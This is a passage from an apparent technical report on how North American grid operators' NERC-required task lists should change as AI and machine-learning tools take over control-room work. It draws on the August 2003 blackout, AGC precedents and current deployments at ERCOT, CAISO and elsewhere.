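Seven entries, Emergency 16 to 22, cover the period after automatic load shedding, when relays have disconnected customers to stop a fall in frequency or voltage. The New York ISO objected to all seven because they began with that condition. It argued that operator tasks such as restoring customers or watching the voltage are the same whether the load was shed automatically or manually.

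This is a good argument against five of the entries, and it gives companies a reason not to duplicate every task for each new tool. It does not work for the other two, Emergency 20 and Emergency 22, because those tasks would not exist without the automation. In Emergency 20, the operator monitors relays that reconnect customers automatically, and in Emergency 22, the operator disables the relays that disconnect customers when frequency falls.

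### The tools that failed in August 2003

On the afternoon of August 14, 2003, two tools stopped working at two organizations responsible for the grid in Ohio. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout* describes the failures in enough detail to identify the supervisory task that was missing or not done in each case.

FirstEnergy, a utility that ran the grid in northern Ohio, lost its alarm software shortly after 14:14. The program stalled while processing an alarm, and new data piled up behind it. The rest of the energy management system generally kept collecting valid readings, so operators could have monitored the grid by repeatedly checking their many displays. They didn't do this because they didn't know the alarms had stopped, and they took the lack of alarms to mean that there were no problems.

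FirstEnergy's operators did have clues. At 14:32 a neighboring utility, American Electric Power, called about a high-voltage line that had tripped and reconnected, but a FirstEnergy operator dismissed the report because his tools showed nothing. While two servers were down, chart recorders in the control room drew flat lines, and apparently no one commented on it. Between 15:05 and 15:42 three major lines tripped after touching overgrown trees.

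An operator told the computer support staff about the alarms at 15:42, 88 minutes after the last valid alarm. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) puts the time before operators began to suspect the alarm software at more than 90 minutes. By 15:46, the only remedy left was to cut off at least 1,500 MW of load around Cleveland and Akron, and even that may have been too late to prevent the cascade that began at 16:06.

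The support staff knew before 15:00 that servers were failing, because the servers paged them automatically. They restarted the main server at 15:08 and saw that all the expected processes were running. But the alarm software was still frozen, and they did not ask the control room whether alarms were coming in.

The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force found that FirstEnergy had no procedures to keep operators continually aware of whether their monitoring tools worked, or to test those tools after repairs. The missing supervisory task was therefore to check that the alarm software worked, both routinely and after repairs. The EMS did not do this for operators, because it had no alarm for the failure of its own alarm system.

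FirstEnergy also lost AGC that afternoon, for 14 minutes and then for 13, when both servers were down. It switched to a backup controller for part of the first outage. The task force found no sign that losing AGC contributed to the blackout. The more developed tasks around AGC may not be the reason, because the outages were short and the task force could not establish how anyone had noticed them.

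At the Midwest ISO, FirstEnergy's reliability coordinator, the problem was that an analyst forgot to turn the state estimator's automatic trigger back on. The estimator normally ran every five minutes. At about 12:15 it produced a solution with too large an error because its model showed a line in service that was actually out. The analyst turned off the trigger to investigate, corrected the model and had good results by 13:07. He then went to lunch, leaving the trigger off.

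Staff discovered this at about 14:40. By then another line had tripped, in a different reliability coordinator's area, and the model did not include the change. When an engineer suggested that this line was the cause, an operator mistakenly replied that it was in service. They settled the question about 20 minutes later, when the operator called PJM. The estimator and the contingency analysis that relied on it were back in full automatic operation at 16:04, two minutes before the cascade. Until then, the Midwest ISO could not warn FirstEnergy that losing one more major line would overload others.

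The task left undone was to return the tool to automatic operation after a repair and confirm that it was running. An analyst had switched it off, so an entry on the System Operators' task list would not have prevented the slip, but it could have limited the damage. An operator whose tasks included checking the time of the latest solution could have noticed within ten or fifteen minutes that a program meant to run every five minutes had stopped.

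These failures came four years before the Generic Task List, yet no entry mentions a failure of the alarm software or the state estimator. The closest are General 33, which is to monitor control center systems and call for help as needed, and the entry on assessment tools. AGC has fifteen entries. One reason may be that AGC moves generators while the other tools only inform people, but the tools whose failure mattered in 2003 only informed people. A company that judges a new tool by whether it can move equipment would likewise omit the failure of an advisory tool from its task list.

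### How far the comparison with AGC holds

AGC is a useful model for the machine-learning tools now entering control rooms in one respect. An operator's work around it can be divided into recognizable tasks: setting it up, checking its inputs, watching its effects, stopping it and doing its job by other means. These tasks don't depend on how a tool produces its output, so a company can look for each of them whenever it installs a new tool.

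Generation 13 and 18, which involve checking the calculation, however, have no direct counterpart for a learned model. ACE comes from a short, published equation with few inputs, so an operator who doubts the −42 MW in the example can recalculate it in a minute and either confirm the number or find an error. A learned model may turn hundreds of readings into a recommendation using a very large number of values set during training. Nobody can repeat that calculation on paper, and running the same model again would repeat any mistake.

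The state estimator is a closer comparison because operators can't recompute its solution by hand either, so they rely on other signs. The estimator compares its solution with the measurements, and at the Midwest ISO a large mismatch revealed the first problem. A learned model may have no such built-in test and may give an equally definite answer whether or not the situation resembles its training data. Its designers can add a warning, but operators then have to know what the warning can miss.

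Operators can sometimes check a tool's answer even when they can't check its calculation. If a tool recommends switching a line, for example, the operator can first simulate the switching in conventional power-flow software. This tests whether the action is safe, but not whether a better one was available. A forecast is harder to check because its accuracy isn't known until hours later. When a tool acts within seconds, the operator has no time to check the action beforehand and can only limit in advance what the tool may do, much as with a special protection system.

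The failures of 2003 also differ from those a company should expect from a learned model, which can run normally while giving plausible but wrong advice. In 2003, the alarm software produced nothing, and the state estimator produced either nothing or a solution with a visible error. Checking that the tools were running would have caught both failures, but the same check would not catch a learned model's wrong advice. AGC with a stuck meter is a closer precedent, although its operator can trace the error to one input, while an operator using a learned model may find nothing wrong with any input.

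Retraining is the other major difference. AGC's settings change too, but an operator can calculate the effect at any frequency. In the example, changing the balancing authority's frequency bias from −50 to −55 would move ACE from −42 to −43 MW. Changes to the rules are also public. When NERC (2023) proposed a revised definition of ACE, it published the wording and explained that the old definition covered only balancing authorities.

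Retraining a model on another year of data may improve its average results but worsen them in a situation that operators care about, such as a winter evening with several lines out. No setting shows where the model's behavior has changed, so the company has to test the old and new versions on the same cases to find out. Operators who learned when to distrust the old version may now be cautious in the wrong situations. The Generic Task List includes adjusting AGC's algorithm (Generation 31), but not learning how a familiar tool behaves after someone else has changed it.

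## Which operator tasks machine-learning tools now take on

By December 2026, North American grid operators were using machine-learning tools to make forecasts and review planned outages. Tools that sort alarms or recommend switching were mostly still in laboratories and trials. None of the operators and laboratories discussed below reports a machine-learning tool that carries out control actions on the BES in real time.

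Most of this information comes from organizations describing their own projects or from companies selling the tools, and it is probably incomplete. Idaho National Laboratory's *Artificial Intelligence in Energy Systems*, which describes work at the lab, covers how vendors are building machine learning into systems that control rooms already have, including the energy management system (EMS). An ordinary software upgrade could therefore bring a machine-learning tool into a control room without anyone thinking of it as a new tool.

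For *The impact of the growing use of machine learning/Artificial Intelligence*, a working group of CIGRE, an international association of power engineers, surveyed 109 participants, including 58 system operators, in 26 countries. The survey ran from late 2022 to early 2023 and covered tools under consideration as well as tools in use. The group later chose five uses to study closely, based on their maturity and the sector's interest: renewable energy forecasting, assessing the grid's stability, managing alarms and reports, visual inspection, and relieving congestion. The list fairly reflects what the industry wanted, but it can't show what a North American control room runs today.

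### Three modes of use

In a November 2024 white paper, NERC distinguished three modes in which a control room can use a machine-learning tool: decision support, co-pilot and active control. For a task list, the important difference between them is how much of the task the operator still does.

Suppose voltage is falling in part of the network. A decision support tool might forecast that the voltage will reach its lower limit in 20 minutes, and the operator works out what to do. A co-pilot recommends switching in a particular capacitor bank, and the operator accepts or rejects the recommendation. A tool in active control switches in the bank itself while the operator watches.

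A decision support tool is always an advisory tool. A co-pilot usually is too, but if clicking "accept" sends the command to the substation, it is an acting tool that needs approval first. Adding this feature can be a small change in the software, but the operator then no longer opens the switching display, finds the bank and operates it, steps during which she might have noticed something wrong.

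### Forecasting

Forecasting is the most established use. Kroposki, in *Generative AI for Grid Operations*, notes that energy systems have used AI for decades, and lists load, generation and price forecasts among its uses in grid operation. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, reports that AI now helps utilities forecast demand and decide which maintenance to do first. Uneven results and results that nobody can audit are holding back wider use.

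ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes two forecasting tools in some detail. ERCOT, which manages about 90 percent of the electric load in Texas, had deployed both by August 2025. One forecasts how much energy the grid's batteries will hold, and the other forecasts the consumption of large flexible loads, such as cryptocurrency mines, which can change their demand quickly. Both tools update every hour and forecast two hours ahead in five-minute steps, and a day and a week ahead in hourly steps. The tool averages forecasts from seven models, and a neural network provides an additional forecast for some extreme weather.

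The tool produces the forecast, but an operator still has to decide whether to believe it and how to respond, for example by calling for more generation before the batteries run down in the evening. Suppose six of the seven models forecast that the batteries will hold 6,000 megawatt-hours at 7 p.m., and the seventh forecasts 2,000. The average is about 5,400, which may look sufficient. If the display shows only the average, the operator can't see that one model forecasts a shortage.

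It is less clear whether these forecasts are part of any System Operator's assigned tasks. ERCOT makes them available across the company on a platform for analyzing market problems. Its list of possible future tools includes a model that would directly warn operators when the weather makes a large forecast error more likely. The model would take over part of the work of judging when to distrust the forecast, but operators would also have to judge when to distrust the model's warnings.

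Santee Cooper, a South Carolina utility, has partnered with Google as it shifts toward AI-driven forecasting, according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*. In *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO*, Khan (2026) lists finer forecasting among the things AI tools can do for PJM and its members.

### Outage review

The clearest case of a tool in production is at the California ISO (CAISO), whose RC West service is the reliability coordinator for much of the western United States. Before a power plant or line goes out of service for maintenance, RC West has to check that the grid can manage without it. Khuhro reports in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* that RC West receives more than 500 new requests for generation outages and 200 for transmission outages every day. Reviewing them takes about 40 hours of analysts' time, or roughly three and a half minutes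 per request.

In July 2025, CAISO and the software vendor OATI announced a pilot of a generative AI tool for outage management. Smart Energy International's *California ISO pilots OATI's generative AI platform purpose-built for the energy industry* (2025) described it as the first use of AI by a US grid operator to streamline such work. AI forecasting is decades old, so the claim is more plausible if it refers only to language models. The tool consists of several agents, which are programs built on language models, each with its own job. According to Energy Central's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot*, the developers tested each agent separately to avoid invented answers. CAISO's chief executive, Mainzer (2025), still called the project a pilot in *ISO 2025 Year in Review* in December 2025, but it was in production by the time of an engineering conference in July 2026.

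Every night, one agent reviews more than 500 requests for the next day in under eight minutes. It checks each request's modeling and effect on the market, compares it with past outages, and flags anomalies in a report that reviewers read in the morning. A second agent answers questions about operating procedures and cites its sources. A third monitors critical outages continuously and alerts staff when conditions change. The reviewers see the evidence behind each recommendation and make the final decision.

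These results come from an executive of the company that sells the tool, although a CAISO representative presented the project at the conference. The eight minutes cover only the computer's running time. Khuhro does not report how long reviewers now spend on a request or how often the agents miss a problem. When an attendee asked about missed events, the panel recommended comparing the tool's results with those of classical methods and keeping people as a second check. Reviewers can catch what the agents miss only if they also look carefully at requests the agents did not flag.

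Operations Support Personnel usually do this work, so much of it falls outside the System Operators' task list. But an outage request must be fully prepared, with all its modeling checked, before it reaches real-time operations. The System Operator who lets the outage begin therefore depends on a review that the agents helped with, and may be the last person who could notice a mistake.

Two parts of the tool do reach the real-time desk: the agent that monitors critical outages and a display of each balancing authority's capacity margin, which is roughly the generation it has to spare. CAISO had no such display before, so it gave operators something new to read and, if they come to rely on it, to check. It didn't relieve them of any existing task.

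### Alarm sorting

Kroposki gives 1,000 alarms an hour as an example of an alarm flood. That is one every 3.6 seconds, too fast for anyone to read and think about each one.

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI, 2026) offers aLLarMa, a tool that anyone can test for free. It picks out the most critical alarms, relates them to the layout of the network, and answers questions in plain English. The National Laboratory of the Rockies, formerly the National Renewable Energy Laboratory, is developing a similar tool called SEA-IT. Choi (2026) presented its dashboard in June 2026 in *Control Room of the Future*. The Department of Energy funds SEA-IT, and its model runs on site because the laboratory considers cloud services incompatible with NERC's cybersecurity rules.

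With either tool, software does the first reading and determines what the operator sees first. The operator still has to confirm what has happened on the grid and respond to it. He also faces a new risk that the sorting tool will rank an important alarm near the bottom of the list. This could mislead him as the silent alarms misled FirstEnergy's operators in 2003, even though the underlying alarm software is working perfectly.

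### Contingency screening

A control room could use a learned model to estimate which equipment losses are dangerous and simulate only those, whereas conventional contingency analysis simulates every loss. This would save time, but an operator would never see a dangerous loss that the model wrongly screened out.

No North American operator discussed here reports using a learned model this way in real time. ERCOT comes closest, with a proposal. Its software for finding the cheapest secure way to run the grid is so slow that ERCOT must limit what it studies in real time, and machine learning might allow more studies. ERCOT calls its assessment of such ideas preliminary.

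AI can also run conventional simulations in greater numbers rather than replace them. One intended use of eGridGPT, another project of the National Laboratory of the Rockies, is to automate outage studies, running 1,000 scenarios in 30 minutes. This is safer in one respect, because a physical model of the grid still produces each result, but the operator or engineer has to check that the software chose the right scenarios and described the results correctly.

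### Recommended switching and redispatch

Recommending an action is the task closest to the operator's core work. *Generative AI for Power Grid Operations* (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024) sets out the plan for eGridGPT, which combines a language model with a digital twin (a running simulation of the grid) to advise operators. The paper calls for rigorous testing, validation and human oversight. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory has described a similar design, in which an agent checks for overloaded lines and voltage violations, looks at transfer paths, reactive power limits and generator settings, and then re-runs contingency analysis on the action it recommends.

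Both laboratories draw on recognition-primed decision, a theory of how experts decide under pressure. In this account, an experienced operator recognizes a situation as similar to an earlier one, quickly tests the response it suggests, and acts. The tools would do much of the recognizing and testing. The operator would then have to judge whether the tool had recognized the situation correctly, which is hard for someone who has seldom had to recognize one unaided.

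Kroposki shows how the exchange might look in SEA-IT. After a series of alarms, the tool prompts the operator with three yes-or-no questions: whether to restart a communication link, re-run a power flow calculation, and redispatch generators through AGC. The second only repeats a calculation, but the third would change the output of power plants. All three take the same keystroke to answer, so an operator used to answering yes to the first two could easily do the same for the third.

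The operating companies are less far along. In its 2025 paper, ERCOT mentions recommending emergency actions such as load shedding only as a possible use of language models. The Midcontinent ISO (MISO), formerly the Midwest ISO, announced a partnership with Microsoft on January 6, 2026, according to Global Transmission's *MISO and Microsoft collaborate on unified data platform*. The partnership's aims include using AI to detect, diagnose and respond to grid conditions, according to ESG Today's *Microsoft, MISO Partner to Modernize Grid for Increased Demand from Data Centers*. Those aims would cover most of a System Operator's job, but they are too general to show which tasks a tool would take over. Larson (2026), in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*, reported in July that the Department of Energy's Genesis Mission funds tools to support operators in real time.

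### Logs, reports and procedures

Writing is an obvious job for a language model, and CAISO already uses one in production for its nightly outage reports. EPRI classes reports, plans and technical studies as process automation, separate from decision support. That distinction is less clear in a control room, because people use reports to make decisions. If a drafted shift log leaves out a line that is still out of service, the next operator starts work with incorrect information about the grid. None of the North American operators discussed here reports using a model to draft System Operators' shift logs.

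At CAISO, a tool now looks up procedures in seconds instead of minutes and provides a citation with each answer. This affects the task list because choosing the correct procedure is part of NERC's sample overload task. If a tool finds the procedure, the operator still has to open the cited document and check that it is current and fits the circumstances. Researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory warn that language models may output data categories that don't exist or fail to follow instructions, and that stale data lead to invalid answers. The citation makes such errors easier to find if someone checks it.

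### Why no tool acts yet

In October 2026, Khan, PJM's chief strategy officer, wrote that the company was not talking about "autonomous operation of the grid" and that the operator's discretion was more important than ever. PJM's best-known AI tool, HyperQ, reviews applications to connect new power plants, which is not a System Operator's task. PJM had already cautioned in *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that AI's potential would take time to realize.

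Choi lists several obstacles: confidentiality agreements keep grid data away from developers, extreme events may not resemble anything in a model's training data, and it is unclear how NERC's certification of operators would apply to an AI. ERCOT adds others, including incomplete and scattered data and a shortage of staff who can build such models. None of these obstacles is permanent, and Kroposki's vision of the future control room includes more automation "especially in emergency condition", which is also when an operator would find it hardest to take over.

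However, a learned model can affect equipment without sending it commands. Grid operators such as ERCOT tell generators how much to produce using conventional dispatch software, which acts on whatever data it receives. ERCOT found that wrong input data caused most of the pricing anomalies in its real-time market, and that some problems could go unnoticed for more than six months. If a company fed a learned forecast directly into its dispatch software, a bad forecast could change power plants' output before anyone reviewed it, even though the forecasting tool would still count as decision support in the company's documents.

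### When habit changes the mode

Developers choose a tool's mode, but operators can change it in practice by how they use the tool. NERC warned in its 2024 white paper that habit can lead operators to act on recommendations without examining them. An operator who has accepted 200 good recommendations in a row has little reason to look hard at the next one. A tool designed as a co-pilot then comes close to active control, even though a person still approves each action.

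CIGRE cites worries in financial markets about over-reliance on AI, and warns that people who oversee decisions less may also understand their effects less. A New York audit of utilities' use of AI found a risk in "growing dependency", in the words of a Utility Dive headline. Measurements from grid control rooms would be much stronger evidence than these warnings.

A company can't detect the change just by counting how often operators accept recommendations. Suppose a tool makes 1,000 recommendations and 20 are wrong. One operator examines all 1,000 and rejects only the 20 wrong ones. Another rejects 20 at random to look attentive, and on average catches fewer than one of the wrong ones. Both have accepted 98 percent. To tell them apart, the company has to find out which recommendations were wrong and whether each operator rejected them.

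Workload can push people the same way, even if nobody decides to stop reviewing. A reviewer with 40 hours for 700 requests has about three and a half minutes for each. If a company cut the time to ten hours because it had installed a tool, the reviewer would have 51 seconds per request, which may be enough to read a recommendation but hardly enough to check the evidence behind it.

Operators who have seen a tool make a few bad recommendations may instead ignore it and go back to doing the whole task themselves. A task list that has them checking the tool's recommendations would then be wrong too. The company therefore needs to watch how operators use the tool before it describes their task.

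The following table sorts the main tools by the mode that their developers describe, or that their proposed use implies.

| Designed mode | Task it touches | Tool | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision support | Forecasting battery energy and large flexible loads | ERCOT's two forecasting tools | Deployed by August 2025 |
| Decision support | Watching critical outages and capacity margins; finding procedures | CAISO's agents and margin display | Production by July 2026 |
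| Decision support | Sorting alarms | aLLarMa, from EPRI | Open for testing, April 2026 |
| Decision support | Screening contingencies | Faster security studies at ERCOT | Proposal, August 2025 |
| Co-pilot | Reviewing planned outages | CAISO's nightly analysis | Production by July 2026 |
| Co-pilot | Responding to alarms, including redispatch | SEA-IT and eGridGPT | Research, June 2026 |
| Co-pilot | Relieving overloads and voltage violations | Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's agent design | Research, July 2026 |
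| Active control | Any real-time control action on the BES | None reported | None |

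## Whether a task given to a tool comes off the list

Suppose a transmission operator's task list has this entry: "Given a falling voltage, switch in a capacitor bank before the voltage reaches its lower limit." The company then installs a controller that does the switching. PER-005-2 has no rule for what happens to the entry. The company could delete it, keep it unchanged, or replace it with entries for the work its operators still do, and each choice has some support in the standard.

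### Removal, retention and replacement

The case for removal is that the list exists to train people. Requirement R1 concerns a training program for System Operators, and under R3 the company verifies only personnel "assigned to perform" a task. Once the controller switches the banks, nobody has that assignment. FERC explained in Order No. 742 (Federal Register, 2010) that a training plan should address the gap between the skills a job task needs and the operator's competence. A task that is no longer part of the job leaves no such gap. Keeping the entry would mean writing lessons and signing check sheets for work that nobody does, which would leave operators less time to practice restoration after a blackout.

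The argument for keeping the task on the list is that the company is still the registered transmission operator and must keep voltage within limits, whoever or whatever switches the capacitor banks. A System Operator is also defined as someone who operates the BES "or directs the operation" of it. An operator who sets the controller's limits and can switch it off is arguably directing the operation of the banks, much like one who telephones a substation and asks for a bank to be switched. On this view, the operator is doing the same task with a better tool, so the entry should stay as it is.

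The argument for replacing the old entry is that it no longer describes the job, since nobody switches banks on a normal day. But somebody still has to watch the controller, stop it if it goes wrong and switch the banks while it is off. People do these tasks in real time, and a mistake could leave the voltage outside its limits, so the tasks belong on the list for the same reasons as the old one. The AGC entries on the 2007 Generic Task List follow this pattern. Replacement also takes the most work, since three new entries for 30 operators mean 90 verifications within six months.

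### The phrase that NERC dropped

The first version of the standard favored taking such a task off the list. A company could argue that a task performed by software was not "performed by its System Operators", a phrase that appeared three times in that version. NERC left the phrase out of part 1.1 of PER-005-2. Read literally, part 1.1 could therefore cover a reliability-related task that no person performs, which would favor keeping the task on the list.

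NERC does not seem to have intended this. In its petition to FERC, NERC called the changes to R1 non-substantive and explained several of them, but gave no reason for dropping the phrase. Elsewhere in the petition, it still described the list as covering tasks "performed by System Operators". NERC's *Consideration of Comments Summary* (2013) gives no reason either, and mentions only editorial changes to make the term for tasks consistent. It is a summary, though, and NERC's rules did not require the drafting team to answer every comment when another ballot was needed.

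The most likely explanation for the omission is that it is left over from an abandoned draft. NERC's *PER-005-2 Mapping Document* (2013) sets the old wording beside the new wording as it stood that September, when R1 also covered staff at transmission owners' local control centers. Those staff are not System Operators, so the old phrase would have been too narrow. A later edition of the *PER-005-2 Mapping Document* (2013) shows that by December NERC had moved them into a separate requirement. R1 again covered only System Operators, but NERC did not restore the phrase. This explanation is an inference from the drafts, but it fits NERC's description of the changes as non-substantive.

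People in the industry also kept reading the list the old way. In comments that NERC collected on the September draft, a group of Midwestern companies described the tasks in part 1.1 as those "performed by the System Operators", although that phrase had already been removed.

An earlier document, NERC's *PER-005 Standards White Paper* (2013), which accompanied the first draft, gives a little support for keeping a task on the list after a tool takes it over. In the paper, a company identifies its reliability-related tasks and then determines which of its personnel conduct them, so a task can be on the list before anyone is assigned to it. But the second step assumes that some of the company's people do conduct the task.

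The missing phrase is not enough reason to keep a task on the list that no person will ever perform, or to delete a task without adding any. Even under the old wording, watching a controller, stopping it and working without it are operator tasks, and the company has to consider whether they are reliability-related.

### Who is assigned and who is responsible

The words "assigned to perform" in R3 are the best textual support for removing the task, but the company itself decides who is assigned. If people have to switch the banks when the controller fails, the company has to assign someone to do it, and R3 then applies to that person. That nobody has the assignment today may only mean the company hasn't planned for the failure.

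Part 3.1, which covers new and modified tasks, also omits the word "assigned". Under it, the company verifies "each of its personnel" whom R1 or R2 covers. The measure, which describes the evidence a company should have, refers to "applicable personnel", so NERC may have meant the same people in both places. Still, a company that changes an entry because of a tool should be cautious about verifying only a few operators.

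Keeping the old entry also has a weakness under R3. If a company kept the entry but assigned nobody to it, the company would have to provide training based on the entry but would never have to check that anyone could switch a bank. If it left both the entry and the assignments unchanged, operators who once passed by switching banks manually would never have to show that they can work with the controller.

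The definition of System Operator supports replacing a task on the list at least as much as keeping it. NERC changed the wording from "monitor and control" to "operates or directs the operation". When some companies asked for the old wording back, NERC replied that "operates" includes monitoring and control. Another commenter, Iberdrola USA, had proposed "makes operational decisions" to exclude people who only carry out decisions, but NERC kept "operates". Under this definition, an operator who spends the shift watching a controller is still operating the BES. But the controller may now be switching the capacitor banks, in which case a list that describes only the switching leaves out what the operator does.

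NERC has a closer rule for work that one person does under another's responsibility. As NERC notes in the petition, a footnote to its certification standard, PER-003-1, lets uncertified staff perform a reliability-related task only under the direct supervision of a certified System Operator at the same operating position. The certified operator has "ultimate responsibility" for how the task is performed. For example, if a trainee switches a capacitor bank, the certified operator supervising her is responsible for it.

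The footnote covers personnel, so it doesn't apply to software. By analogy, it supports keeping the operator's skill, since nobody can supervise a trainee's switching well without knowing how to switch a bank. But an operator can see what a trainee is about to do and stop her. A controller may act on dozens of banks within seconds, so training based on the old entry would provide only some of the skills an operator would need to supervise it.

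### A duty to ensure that the work gets done

The operating standards show more clearly why operators still have a part in work given to a tool. The best example is the Real-time Assessment, which evaluates the grid's present condition and what would happen if it lost a piece of equipment. Control rooms usually produce one by running the state estimator and then contingency analysis.

In the versions in force in the mid-2020s, two NERC standards (TOP-001 for transmission operators and IRO-008 for reliability coordinators) require the company to ensure that a Real-time Assessment is performed at least once every 30 minutes. A company should check the current text before relying on it, because the argument depends on the verb "ensure".

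NERC's Glossary allows the assessment to come from the company's internal systems or from third-party services. It lists inputs the assessment must reflect, such as load, generation and equipment outages, but doesn't prescribe a method of calculation. The company may therefore use third-party software for the whole calculation, but it must still ensure that the assessment happens.

Suppose a transmission operator buys its assessments from a vendor whose software runs every five minutes. The last valid result arrives at 2:00 p.m., and then the service fails without an alarm. The company needs another assessment by 2:30. If an operator notices the failure at 2:15, after three missed runs, she has 15 minutes to get an assessment another way, such as from the company's own contingency analysis or a study by the reliability coordinator. If she notices at 2:35, the company has already missed the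 deadline. The vendor may owe the company money, but the contract doesn't transfer the company's duty under the standard.

In this example, the tool does the calculation, but the operator has to know how old the latest result is, recognize when it is too old or invalid, and obtain another in time. These are Real-time tasks, and reliability can depend on them, as it did at the Midwest ISO in 2003.

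A company that deleted "perform a Real-time Assessment" and added nothing would have no entry for the work its operators still have to do. If it kept the entry unchanged, its trainers might teach only how to run the software. "Ensure that a valid assessment is available every 30 minutes" would be more accurate, with a separate entry for producing an assessment when the usual source has failed.

This argument has two limits. First, the duty belongs to the company, not a particular operator, so the company could assign the monitoring to IT staff or a second program. But if that program raises an alarm at 3 a.m., somebody in the control room has to respond. Second, the argument applies directly only where a standard requires the company to ensure a result. For other work, the company has to judge whether reliability depends on the result. Reliability clearly depends on voltage, but it may not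 depend on a report that a tool now drafts.

### Staff who act under supervision

FERC has dealt with a similar question about people, the staff of local control centers that carry out instructions from regional operators such as PJM. In 2007 it told NERC to require training for these staff. NERC replied that no separate provision was necessary, because the registered transmission operator has the "ultimate responsibility" for its functions even when others carry them out.

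FERC rejected this argument in *System Personnel Training Reliability Standards* (2010), the proposal that preceded its approval of the first version. It said that which company answers for compliance is a separate issue from whether the people doing the work need training. This undercuts the simplest case for keeping a task on the list, because the company's continuing responsibility for voltage doesn't show which skills its operators now need.

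Ontario's grid operator then argued that staff who simply implement directives should not need the same rigorous training as those who make independent decisions. In Order No. 742, FERC refused to reopen the question. Local staff control a significant part of the grid by following step-by-step instructions or applying predefined procedures, and they have to understand their duties to perform them effectively and on time. They can also act independently, for instance to protect equipment or form stable islands (separate sections of grid that can run on their own) during restoration. FERC concluded that leaving them out of the training standard created a reliability gap.

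How far this carries over depends on the operator's position relative to the tool. An operator who carries out a tool's recommendations is in much the same position as the local staff. Both act on what someone or something else has worked out, but they need to understand the action and can refuse it. FERC's reasoning is even stronger here, because PJM's instructions come from a trained and certified person, while a tool's recommendation may reach the operator without anyone having reviewed it.

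PER-005-2 makes an exception for dispatchers at generating companies who relay instructions to power plants without modifying them. An operator who accepts every recommendation from a tool is in a different position, although a company might argue that this operator is also just a relay. A System Operator or someone else has already judged the instruction that the dispatcher relays, but nobody judges the tool's recommendation unless the operator does.

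An operator who supervises a tool that acts is more like PJM's operator than the local staff, and Order No. 742 offers less guidance on that position. However, FERC required training for both the regional staff who made the decisions and the local staff who did the switching. Dividing the work did not reduce either group's need for training. If software takes over one of these roles, the person in the other still needs training.

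The analogy is weakest for an operator who cannot stop the tool or change what it does. FERC relied partly on the local staff's authority to act independently, which this operator lacks. He may still need to recognize and report a failure, but training him to override the tool would be of little use.

FERC was also deciding who needed training, not what belonged on a task list, so its reasoning is persuasive here but not binding. It said training should be tailored to the functions local staff actually perform. When a tool takes over a task, that reasoning supports replacing the task's entry on the list, since an operator's training should match the work that is left.

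### Four questions for each entry

A company can apply these arguments using the short procedure below, which is a suggestion and does not come from any standard or handbook. If the tool takes over only part of an entry, the company should first split the entry and then answer the questions for each part.

1. **Who acts?** If an operator still carries out the action, the entry stays, with any changes needed to describe the tool's part accurately. If the tool acts, with or without approval, the entry no longer describes normal work and the company has to go on to the other questions before deciding what to do with it.
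2. **Who can stop the action?** If an operator can block it, reverse it or switch off the tool, doing so is a task for the list. If only an engineer or the vendor can, the operator's task is to recognize the problem and call them.
3. **Does time allow a human check?** If it does, checking the output before it takes effect is a task. If it doesn't, the operator's tasks are to set the tool's limits beforehand and watch the results afterwards.
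4. **Must people do the work if the tool fails?** If so, the old entry stays on the list as a takeover task, with a new condition such as "Given that the controller is out of service". If not, it may be possible to retire the entry.

The company should answer the third question with numbers. The time available for a check is the time until the grid is in danger minus the time needed to carry out the action. If a check takes longer than that, requiring operators to check every output would only give them a reason to approve outputs without looking.

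The fourth question should cover emergencies as well as ordinary days. A tool may work well for years and then be useless during restoration after a blackout, when network conditions are very different from those in its training data.

### Three tools put through the procedure

The table applies the questions to three hypothetical tools. In the first column, a balancing authority uses a learned model to forecast load for the next four hours. In the other two, a transmission operator uses a tool that recommends changes in generation to relieve overloaded lines, and a controller that switches capacitor banks automatically.

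| | Load forecast | Redispatch recommendation | Voltage controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts? | The tool forecasts; the operator calls for generation | The operator | The tool |
| Who can stop it? | The operator, by using another forecast | The operator, by not calling the plants | The operator, by switching to manual control |
| Time for a check? | Yes | Usually | Not before each action |
| Must people do the work if it fails? | No, a second program takes over | Yes | Yes |
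| The old entry | Retire the manual method | Keep | Keep as a takeover task |
| Work to add | Judge the forecast; change to the second program | Check the recommendation | Set limits; watch the results; stop the controller |

The old load-forecasting entry was "Forecast load for the next four hours by comparison with a similar past day, and call for generation if reserves will fall short." The tool takes over only the forecast, so the company splits the entry and keeps the call for generation on the list. Operators have time to compare the forecast with actual load during the hour. If the tool fails, an older statistical program can replace it, so operators don't have to go back to looking for similar days.

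These answers could change if both programs depend on the same weather feed, because one failure could disable both and operators would need the manual method after all. They could also change if the company connects the forecast directly to its dispatch software, because the tool then in effect acts, and operators need a way to disconnect it.

**Redispatch recommendation.** A line with a limit of 500 megawatts (MW) is carrying 540 MW. The tool recommends lowering plant A by 90 MW and raising plant B by the same amount. Of each megawatt that plant A produces, 0.35 MW flows over the line. Each extra megawatt from plant B reduces the flow by 0.15 MW. The operator can check the arithmetic:

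540 − (90 × 0.35) − (90 × 0.15) = 540 − 31.5 − 13.5 = 495 MW

The recommendation would bring the line within its limit, but it might overload another line. To check, the operator needs to run a power-flow simulation, which takes four minutes. Suppose the line can carry the overload for 30 minutes, and the telephone calls and changes in output take 18. That leaves 12 minutes, enough to run the simulation first. If the line could carry the overload for only 20 minutes, only two minutes would be left, so the operator would have to start changing the plants' output and run the simulation while it changed.

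NERC's sample entry on overloads still fits this work, so the company keeps it and adds an entry for checking the recommendation. The company should also verify that operators can do the overload task with the tool switched off, since an operator who has only accepted recommendations may not be able to find a redispatch without it.

If the company later adds a button that sends an approved recommendation straight to the plants, the tool becomes an acting tool. The check then matters more, because nobody at a plant can question the instruction before it takes effect.

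The voltage controller makes a decision every ten seconds, so an operator can't check each one. He can set the voltage range it must keep to and how many times it may switch each bank in an hour, then watch whether the voltage stays in range. The company keeps the old entry as a takeover task, even though the tool does all the normal work in it, because the operator on duty has to control the city's voltage when the controller is off.

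When some controllers fail, they might hand over to simple automatic settings at each substation. That would give the operator time, but the grid would still need manual switching unless those settings could handle every condition the company plans for, including a storm that takes out several lines.

### When an entry can be retired

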